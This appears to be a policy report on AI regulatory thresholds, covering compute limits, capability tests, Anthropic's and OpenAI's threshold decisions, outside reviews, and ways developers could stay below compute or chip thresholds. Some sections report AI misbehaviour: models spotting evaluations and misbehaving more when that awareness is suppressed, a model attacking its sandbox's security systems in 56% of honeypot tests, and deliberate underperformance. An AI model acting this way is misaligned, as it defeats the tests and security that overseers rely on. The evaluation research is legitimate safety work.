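In autumn 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to a draft federal bill that set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. His post of 17 October, partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), attributed the bill to Anthropic and asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. On 30 November he said the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

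Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The statement is better evidence than an estimate based on test scores, because Anthropic holds the training logs.

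The two claims count compute differently. McCandlish's covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, according to a follow-up post cited by backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. His claim is about "most" of one company's models, without naming them. EconoTimes reports Sacks's figure without naming a model or saying whether it includes anything beyond the first stage of training. Sacks's figure is twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, so it is plausible for the very largest runs of 2026 but much less so for a typical leading model.

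Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN's thread, guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train and that the Claude Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 took fewer. If so, a 10^26 threshold would still catch Anthropic's most capable models but miss the tier just behind them.

Nesov also points out that a rough 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, just as a finer 16-bit one does. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, 8-bit arithmetic is about 4.4 times faster, so the same chips running for the same time could perform more than four times as many FLOP. Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations for the first Opus 4 models. Part of the revised guess is that Anthropic used 16-bit operations instead. A threshold that doesn't specify the precision can therefore treat two similar training runs differently.

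McCandlish's statement weakens the argument that the frontier models have always been those with the most compute. Grok 3 used at least 4.5 times as much compute as the Claude models he described, which came out at least a year later and were more capable. A 10^26 threshold catches Grok 3 but misses those Claude models. Grok 4 had already raised doubts about the argument in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. According to the article, some people blamed a lack of the algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

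A model trained with a hundredth of its contemporaries' compute is still very unlikely to match them on general ability. But better methods now seem able to make up for differences of about fivefold, and models around the 10^26 threshold differ by about that much.

Kumar and Manning, like Epoch, expected the number of models above 10^26 to grow quickly as leading companies scaled up, but one of those companies has now disclosed that most of its models are below the line. The true number at the end of 2026 is therefore probably nearer the low ends of the forecast ranges, 12 and 10, than the central figures of 24 and 30. Epoch's older estimates for Claude models, several of which it inferred from test scores, are also in doubt. If Anthropic's methods were already unusually efficient in 2025, Claude Opus 4 may have been below 10^26 as well.

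Anthropic has recommended a 10^25 threshold since June, so it has an interest in the outcome. But McCandlish said that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it believes its training is more efficient than theirs, although it cannot see their data. He also expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much. A fixed threshold would then miss more cases.

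### Small biological models

Compute is a less reliable proxy for danger in specialised models than in general ones, because a narrow model can be very good at one thing with little training. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

One of the largest biological AI models is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released with its partners in February 2025. It learns from DNA sequences the way a language model learns from text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so by the usual formula its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, which designs proteins, took about half as much.

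Later in 2025, a team at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs in the lab, and 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses do not infect people and may help to treat infections. As a precaution, Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

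Compute doesn't reflect whether a developer removed dangerous sequences from the training data, so two models with identical compute could carry very different risks. A compute threshold would treat them the same, and a ranking by compute would put both below Sora, a video-generation model.

So far, biological models are only possible examples of dangerous systems that the thresholds miss. Nobody has caused an outbreak with one, and a user needs a laboratory and considerable skill to turn a sequence into a virus. A general chatbot that coaches a novice through the laboratory work may be more dangerous, and compute ranks chatbots better than other kinds of model. Lowering the European or Californian threshold would not bring Evo 2 under either law, because both apply only to general-purpose models.

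### Supercomputer export controls in the 1990s

An earlier U.S. computing threshold shifted over more than a decade. During the Cold War, the United States restricted sales of fast computers to countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Regulators rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS in 1991, and the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994.

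In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The third included China, India and Russia, and exporters needed a licence to sell computers there above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. In a 1997 defence act, Congress also required exporters to notify the government ten days before sending any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier, and required the president to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising that figure.

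Ordinary computers soon passed these limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as so fast that the government classed it as a weapon. The civilian limit had not changed for almost four years, but the administration and its successor then raised it five times in two and a half years.

| Announced | Licence limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
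| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit grew 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months. It only went up, because the officials who set it were mostly trying to exempt machines that anyone could buy.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, twice criticised how the government justified its limits. The 1995 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study, commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. The auditors reported in 1998 that the study lacked empirical evidence for that conclusion and had not analysed what countries of concern could do with the faster machines. In 2002 they found that the government had not properly justified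 the increase to 190,000 MTOPS.

Their report of December 2000 went further and called the whole system ineffective. Buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed the controlled machines, so a limit on each machine could no longer keep that computing power out of reach. By then the limit was also holding up sales of ordinary business machines. The auditors also judged MTOPS an outdated measure of computer performance, but the government kept it until 2006, when it switched to a new measure of speed.

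## Capability tests: how reliably they detect dangerous abilities

Testing a model directly removes some of the guesswork in a compute threshold. A good test detects an ability however the model acquired it, so the tester doesn't need to know how efficient the developer's methods were. But the tester still has to infer whether the model has a dangerous ability from exercises that only resemble the dangerous task.

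### How a developer sets a capability threshold

The developer first describes in writing how a model could lead to disaster. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. They then define a "Critical Capability Level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of those paths.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The other two thresholds cover AI systems that could carry out catastrophic sabotage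 and AI systems that automate research. Unlike Google and OpenAI, Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking.

It would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so developers test parts of the scenario with exam questions about laboratory problems, harmless experiments that need the same skills, and expert-graded attack plans. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

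Models keep improving between tests, so the developer also needs a warning level below the dangerous one, which Google calls an alert threshold. Suppose a company believes that a score of 80% on some test would mean real danger. Scores rise by 3 points a month, the company tests every four months, and outsiders with better tools could get 10 points more out of the model. The warning level should then be

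80 − (3 × 4) − 10 = 58%

If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the warning level has to fall to 46%. Progress has sped up by about that much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of software task a model can complete half the time now doubles every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's early 2025 estimate. At these rates, that length now grows about 3.2-fold over a six-month gap between assessments, up from about 1.8-fold.

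When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. They may also respond by moving the alert threshold if the model still seems far from danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking in 2025, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains, with proportionately lighter precautions.

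The last step is safeguards, which are security against theft of the model and controls on what users can get it to do. Google can accept the remaining risk partly because rival models are just as capable and have few protections. Anthropic's position has changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself, because if careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

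### Trials with and without AI help

An uplift trial is the most direct way to measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others only the internet, and compare how well they do. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have run such trials on their own models. Active Site, a biosecurity research group, ran a later one, as did a team from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

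| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Answer questions on the stages of a biological attack | With GPT-4, accuracy rose 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; neither was significant |
| Meta, 2024 | 62 employees, some of them hacking experts | Break into a practice computer, an hour without AI and an hour with it | Novices completed 22% more steps with Llama 3; not significant |
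| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups without weapons expertise | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon, over two days | Average score 25% with the internet, 63% with Claude Opus 4 |
| Active Site, 2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks of the kind needed to build a virus | 6.6% finished the core sequence with the internet, 5.2% with AI |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Novices | Biology problems on a computer | People with AI were 4.2 times as accurate |

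The results depend heavily on what counts as success. Novices with AI did far better on problems they could solve at a desk. In Active Site's laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with AI finished, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few finished that the trial could hardly have detected a doubling of the completion rate. There were hints of a smaller benefit, such as in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

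Laboratory work is closer to the harm that the thresholds describe, so Active Site's result deserves more weight than any written test. It suggests that desk tests overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices, probably because novices also struggle to handle cells and equipment. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on practical laboratory questions in SecureBio's virology exam, about twice the average of expert virologists answering in their own specialities, yet novices with models of that generation rarely completed the laboratory work.

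Trials of this kind are also slow. Active Site ran its experiment in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then, developers had released stronger models than the ones the participants used. A null result for an old model is weak evidence about a new one. It might still justify lighter safeguards for the old model, but the upper end of the range is a 2.6-fold improvement, which would be serious if the task were making a weapon.

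### Better prompting and tools

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers didn't draw out its best performance. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and how well testers do it can reverse a test's conclusion.

In 2024 Meta published a set of hacking tests on which the leading models did badly. Google's security researchers ran similar models on two of the test categories, but gave them a debugger, a way to browse the code and several attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one kind of memory error, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder kind. A capability threshold of 0.5 on either test would have cleared the models under Meta's set-up and stopped the top scorer under Google's.

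Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that, in its own safety tests, its models solved 29% of a set of hacking exercises written for high-school students. Later that year Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reached 95% on the same set with plain prompting, ordinary tools and repeated attempts. Palisade used newer models from OpenAI, so its testing methods explain only part of the gap.

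The Scale AI and SecureBio trial found something similar in biology. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full help. An uplift trial can therefore understate what a more skilful user would achieve.

These errors mostly make a model look safer than it is. Poor elicitation misses abilities, and outsiders have months after release to find better methods than the testers had. For misuse, Google says its tests need to be conservative because others may put far more effort into drawing out an ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven of 12 companies' policies dealt with elicitation.

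### Models that recognise a test

Testers also need the model to behave in the test as it would elsewhere. In 2025, researchers led by Joe Needham checked whether models could tell which of 1,000 transcripts came from evaluations and which from real use. They scored each model on how often it would rank a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92.

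Models sometimes remark that they may be being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

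A model's ability to recognize a test matters most when the test measures what the model chooses to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes "honeypot" tests, which gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, and its successor, Astra, never did. The drop may well be a real improvement, since OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, but a model that was better at spotting honeypots would produce the same result.

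Capability tests are less affected by whether a model knows it is being watched, because a model that writes a working exploit has shown the skill either way. However, a model that deliberately underperforms could make a dangerous ability look absent.

### Tests that models outgrow

Once models get nearly everything right on a test, it can show that they have passed some level, but not how far beyond it they are. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this has happened with Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research, and that the company is now less confident in rating that risk "low". Kinniment and colleagues report that the length of task public models can handle rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. To measure the longer lengths, testers need tasks that take skilled people more than a day, and they need to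 time people doing them.

The answers to old tests can also end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The new test is better than a contaminated one, but it covers only one program, and its answers will eventually end up in training data too.

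Anthropic's threshold for automated research now relies less on tests. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress runs at twice both its expected rate and its fastest rate over any extended period without much AI help, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

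Models cannot outgrow a measure of how much AI progress has sped up, and such a speed-up is close to what people fear. But the speed-up can be observed only after it has begun, so Anthropic would have to act on a forecast to respond sooner, which its policy allows. There is also no agreed way to determine how much of the speed-up came from automation and how much from new chips or more staff.

### Claude Opus 4

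Anthropic made the first big decision under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in May 2025. The version then in force allowed the company to release a model with ordinary protections only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Otherwise the model needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. It said it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it with the stricter protections as a precaution.

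In the planning trial, participants with Opus 4 scored 63% and those without it 25%, an improvement of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would rise substantially at a fivefold improvement. The groups were small, and each score had a margin of error of 13 points. At the ends of those margins, the improvement could be as small as 1.3 times (50 ÷ 38) or more than sixfold (76 ÷ 12).

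The fivefold mark was also a poor fit for this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold improvement. Anthropic treated a result well short of the mark as a reason for caution, which in hindsight was sensible.

Active Site's later results suggest that models of that generation gave novices only modest help with lab work, so Opus 4 may have been flagged unnecessarily. Even so, adding filters wouldn't have been a mistake, because a very small probability of a pandemic is enough to justify them, and Anthropic could still sell the model.

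The safeguards that Anthropic's threshold triggered included classifiers, programs that block conversations about making biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which probably limited the danger, but Anthropic did not notice the failure for eleven months.

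### Astra

OpenAI's decision on Astra took place in stages. On 7 August 2026 it announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model is at that level if it can do either of two things without step-by-step human guidance:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems
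- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's autonomous work, including training and evaluation. It had also stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face incident, which involved a different OpenAI model.

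On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Besides the V8 tests, experts had tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the user opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

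These are much stronger data than exam scores because the flaws were real and previously unknown. However, the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published evidence covers a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. OpenAI had to extrapolate, and it did so on the cautious side.

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would have to get past other filters, and OpenAI limits the most advanced hacking functions to approved users. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring requires roughly 20% more computation. The test let OpenAI limit this extra computation to its strongest models.

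Astra also shows how late capability thresholds can take effect. OpenAI had already built the model and was using it when its evaluations flagged the danger, whereas a compute threshold could have flagged the model before training began, if the run was large enough. Testing earlier versions during training shortens the delay, but only if the developer tests often and takes the results seriously. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model behind the Hugging Face incident because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

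### Who checks the developer

Companies judge their own models, and at Anthropic the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out a lot. Anthropic has gone further by giving METR access to its reports, and METR's reviews are the best outside evidence of how reliable these judgements are.

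In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the August rating as their best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

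The review was fairly light, relying only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The agreement on "low" is therefore weak independent confirmation. The criticisms deserve more weight because Anthropic could have blocked them.

If the risk is thought to be low mainly because the models aren't capable enough to do serious damage, that conclusion is only as reliable as the capability tests, and it stops holding as the models improve. METR returned to the question two weeks later, with much more access, including private data, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for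 automated research. Two groups of specialists with much of the same evidence could not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

METR had been blunter about Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. It wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

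Developers can also move the thresholds. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and its August report describes new wording for two of the four thresholds, those on automated research and novel weapons. On 18 August, while still deciding whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework that defines the term. Both companies had a fair reason, since definitions from 2023 fit the models of 2026 badly. A legislature could not have reacted so fast. But a company can also loosen a threshold that its next model is about to cross. California's SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

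## Technical evidence: ways to stay below a compute or chip threshold

A compute threshold counts only certain operations, so unlike a capability test, it misses any ability a model gains from operations it doesn't count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways a developer can gain ability like this: fine-tuning an existing model, training a new model with help from an old one, enlarging a small trained model, or using more computation for each answer. The paper's estimates of how much counted compute these methods save are rough, because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

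### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is extra training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can greatly improve particular skills but rarely adds broad new abilities. For instance, Google's Minerva became much better at mathematics after fine-tuning on mathematical text, which used less than a tenth of the compute of the original training.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much extra compute would improve a model in general. A language model's prediction error falls roughly with the 0.15th power of compute, and random variation between runs is about 1%. An improvement therefore has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident that it is real, which takes

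(1 ÷ 0.98)^(1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute. They would count fine-tuning towards a threshold only above 15%. That is reasonable for general ability but a poor guide to narrow, dangerous skills. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite earlier research in which a specialised data set improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in compute.

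The simplest way to evade a threshold would be to train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, stop, and then "fine-tune" it on general text with 5 × 10^25 more. President Biden's executive order left unclear whether the second run counted. California counts both runs, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and so does New York. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model, even after release.

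Counting compute is harder when a second company modifies the model. Under the guidelines, that company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total, 1.19 × 10^25, is above the EU threshold, but neither company has the heavier duties because the addition is just under a third. If the second company adds 3.1 × 10^24 instead, it becomes a provider and has to count the original compute as well, which puts its total above the threshold.

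For a model this size the gap is small, but it grows with the original model's training compute. A company could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the EU threshold, to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 and still not become a provider. If it can't learn or estimate the original figure, its limit is a third of 10^25. The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It expected few modifications to reach a third of the original compute in 2025, and it calls the criterion indicative, so it could depart from it.

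The gap is wider in New York. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model, so a company that adds 9 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model appears to have no duties.

### Distillation and other reuse

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten. In their most direct comparison, though, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

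Recent reasoning models show more clearly what a student can learn. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and several student models trained on R1's worked solutions. On a competition mathematics exam, R1 scored 80%, while students with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 73%, 56% and 29%. A team led by Niklas Muennighoff of Stanford then fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 solutions written by a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on the same exam rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also made it reason for longer. The fine-tuning used at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is negligible compared with any legal threshold.

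Both results have limits. The students started from capable models already trained on trillions of words, so distillation mostly taught them to use abilities they already had. Smaller students also performed worse. And someone has to train the teacher first, so distillation helps a developer who is catching up much more than a company trying to build the world's strongest model.

When a provider distills a model, the EU requires it to count the computation that generates private training data, including discarded examples, but not the computation that trained the teacher. For example, generating 5 trillion tokens with a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training a 70-billion-parameter student on them would take another 2 × 10^24. The student's total of 6 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold, although the teacher's training compute was nearly four times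 the threshold.

A developer could also keep the teacher secret and release only the student. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, suggests that a company could do this by never selling the teacher in Europe, but notes that the EU can also classify a model by its test results. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product it sells, which might cover a teacher in regular use. Large developers must also send California and New York summaries of internal risks, which cover the teacher but not the student.

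New York briefly addressed distillation directly. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. It also had to be smaller than the original and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. The clause would therefore mainly have caught the smaller models of companies that also trained the large ones. A start-up copying a rival's chatbot would usually have escaped, and might not have known whether the rival's model had taken 10^26 operations to train.

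Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendment removed the clause. Governor Hochul had objected that the original bill as a whole "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The clause itself seems to have been removed because California's law had no equivalent.

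Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss two methods from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In kickstarting, a trained program guides a new one. In one experiment, the new program matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and ended up 42% better. In reincarnation, developers reuse earlier training to speed up a new run. This cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match the old program, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the goal was to beat it. These experiments used game-playing programs, so the savings for language models could be quite different.

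### Enlarging a trained model

A developer can also train a small model, add new parameters to it, and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20% to 76%, depending on the method. The language models in those experiments were tiny by current standards, with at most a few hundred million parameters, and the 76% figure comes from an image model.

Halving the compute would let a developer match the ability of a 10^26 model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Ordinary progress in training methods saves about as much in eight months. When one developer does both the small model's training and the later training, the European and state laws count both, so the method lowers the counted total only by the compute it saves.

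### Computation at answering time

The fourth route is to have the model reason longer or make repeated attempts at each answer, which adds nothing to training compute. A common rule for efficient training, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, helps estimate how large the effect could be. Training a model with P parameters then takes 6 × P × 20P = 120P² operations, so a model trained with 10^24 operations has about 90 billion parameters. Writing each token takes two operations per parameter, or about 2 × 10^11.

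Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to answer a question can improve a model's performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26. Gains mostly level off after that, except in mathematics and coding.

Recent results suggest that a weaker model can match or beat a stronger one by using more compute when it runs. Goemans and colleagues report that a method for combining many attempts let Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, match OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model. By the usual formula, Qwen3-4B took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

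Extra attempts help most when there is a way to tell which one is right. Programs can be tested, and an attack on a computer can be tried to see if it works. A laboratory protocol for making a virus is harder to check, so this way of staying below a threshold probably matters more for hacking than for biological weapons.

Whether the cost is a deterrent also depends on who is paying. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, a thousandfold increase makes it $10. A service with a billion users couldn't afford that, but an attacker who needs one working exploit easily could. Pistillo and Villalobos reasonably expect the expense to discourage developers, but it won't discourage everyone who downloads an open model.

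No regime counts the computation used to run a model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code do not address it, and the state laws count only training and later modifications. New York's original act came closest because it required developers to test whether running a model with more computing resources would raise the risk of critical harm. Its replacement dropped that requirement.

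Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy computation at answering time into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the count. This would be hard to apply because the conversion rate differs between tasks, and a developer that releases its model openly cannot know how long other people will run it.

### Whether anyone has done this on purpose

There is no public evidence that any developer has trained below a legal threshold in order to avoid it. All four methods have ordinary commercial uses. Distillation, for example, became popular after a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, eight years before the first compute threshold, and companies use it because small models are cheaper to run. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is just as dangerous whatever the developer's motive, but the motive affects the remedy. Counting compute more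 completely is enough if developers are only trying to save money, but developers who are trying to avoid the rule will look for other operations that aren't counted.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train. This looks like the result of efficient training, because a company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to disclose it while also recommending a threshold ten times lower.

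Stronger evidence would be an internal plan that chose the size of a training run to fit the legal threshold, or a run that stopped just below the threshold when its schedule called for more compute. Selling a larger model everywhere except Europe would also raise suspicion, although a company might have other reasons for doing so. Economists who study banks look for bunching, an excess of firms just below a size limit. Outsiders can't yet do that for AI models, because Epoch AI's score-based estimates of training compute are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP is hard to tell from one at 2 × 10^25.

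Regulators are not much better able to detect evasion. A European provider's own estimate may be off by 30%, so a reported 8 × 10^24 could really be 1.04 × 10^25, and a company that believes it is below the threshold need not notify anyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to check whether developers have got round a threshold. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none exist. The rules are also new. California's duties began in January 2026 and the EU's fines in August, and developers had probably planned many of the current models before then.

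### Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips

Design to a threshold is much easier to spot in chips, because manufacturers publish the specifications. On 7 October 2022 the U.S. Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered a chip that met two conditions:

- a processing performance of at least 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
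- links that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips

Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The link condition targeted the kind of cluster that had undermined the controls of the 1990s. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, so slow links leave them idle.

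But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by lowering either one. Nvidia reduced the speed of the links and left the processing performance alone. It announced the A800 within about a month and the H800, a version of the faster H100, in March 2023. Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

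| Chip | Processing performance | Links (gigabytes a second) | Licence under October 2022 rule | Licence under October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

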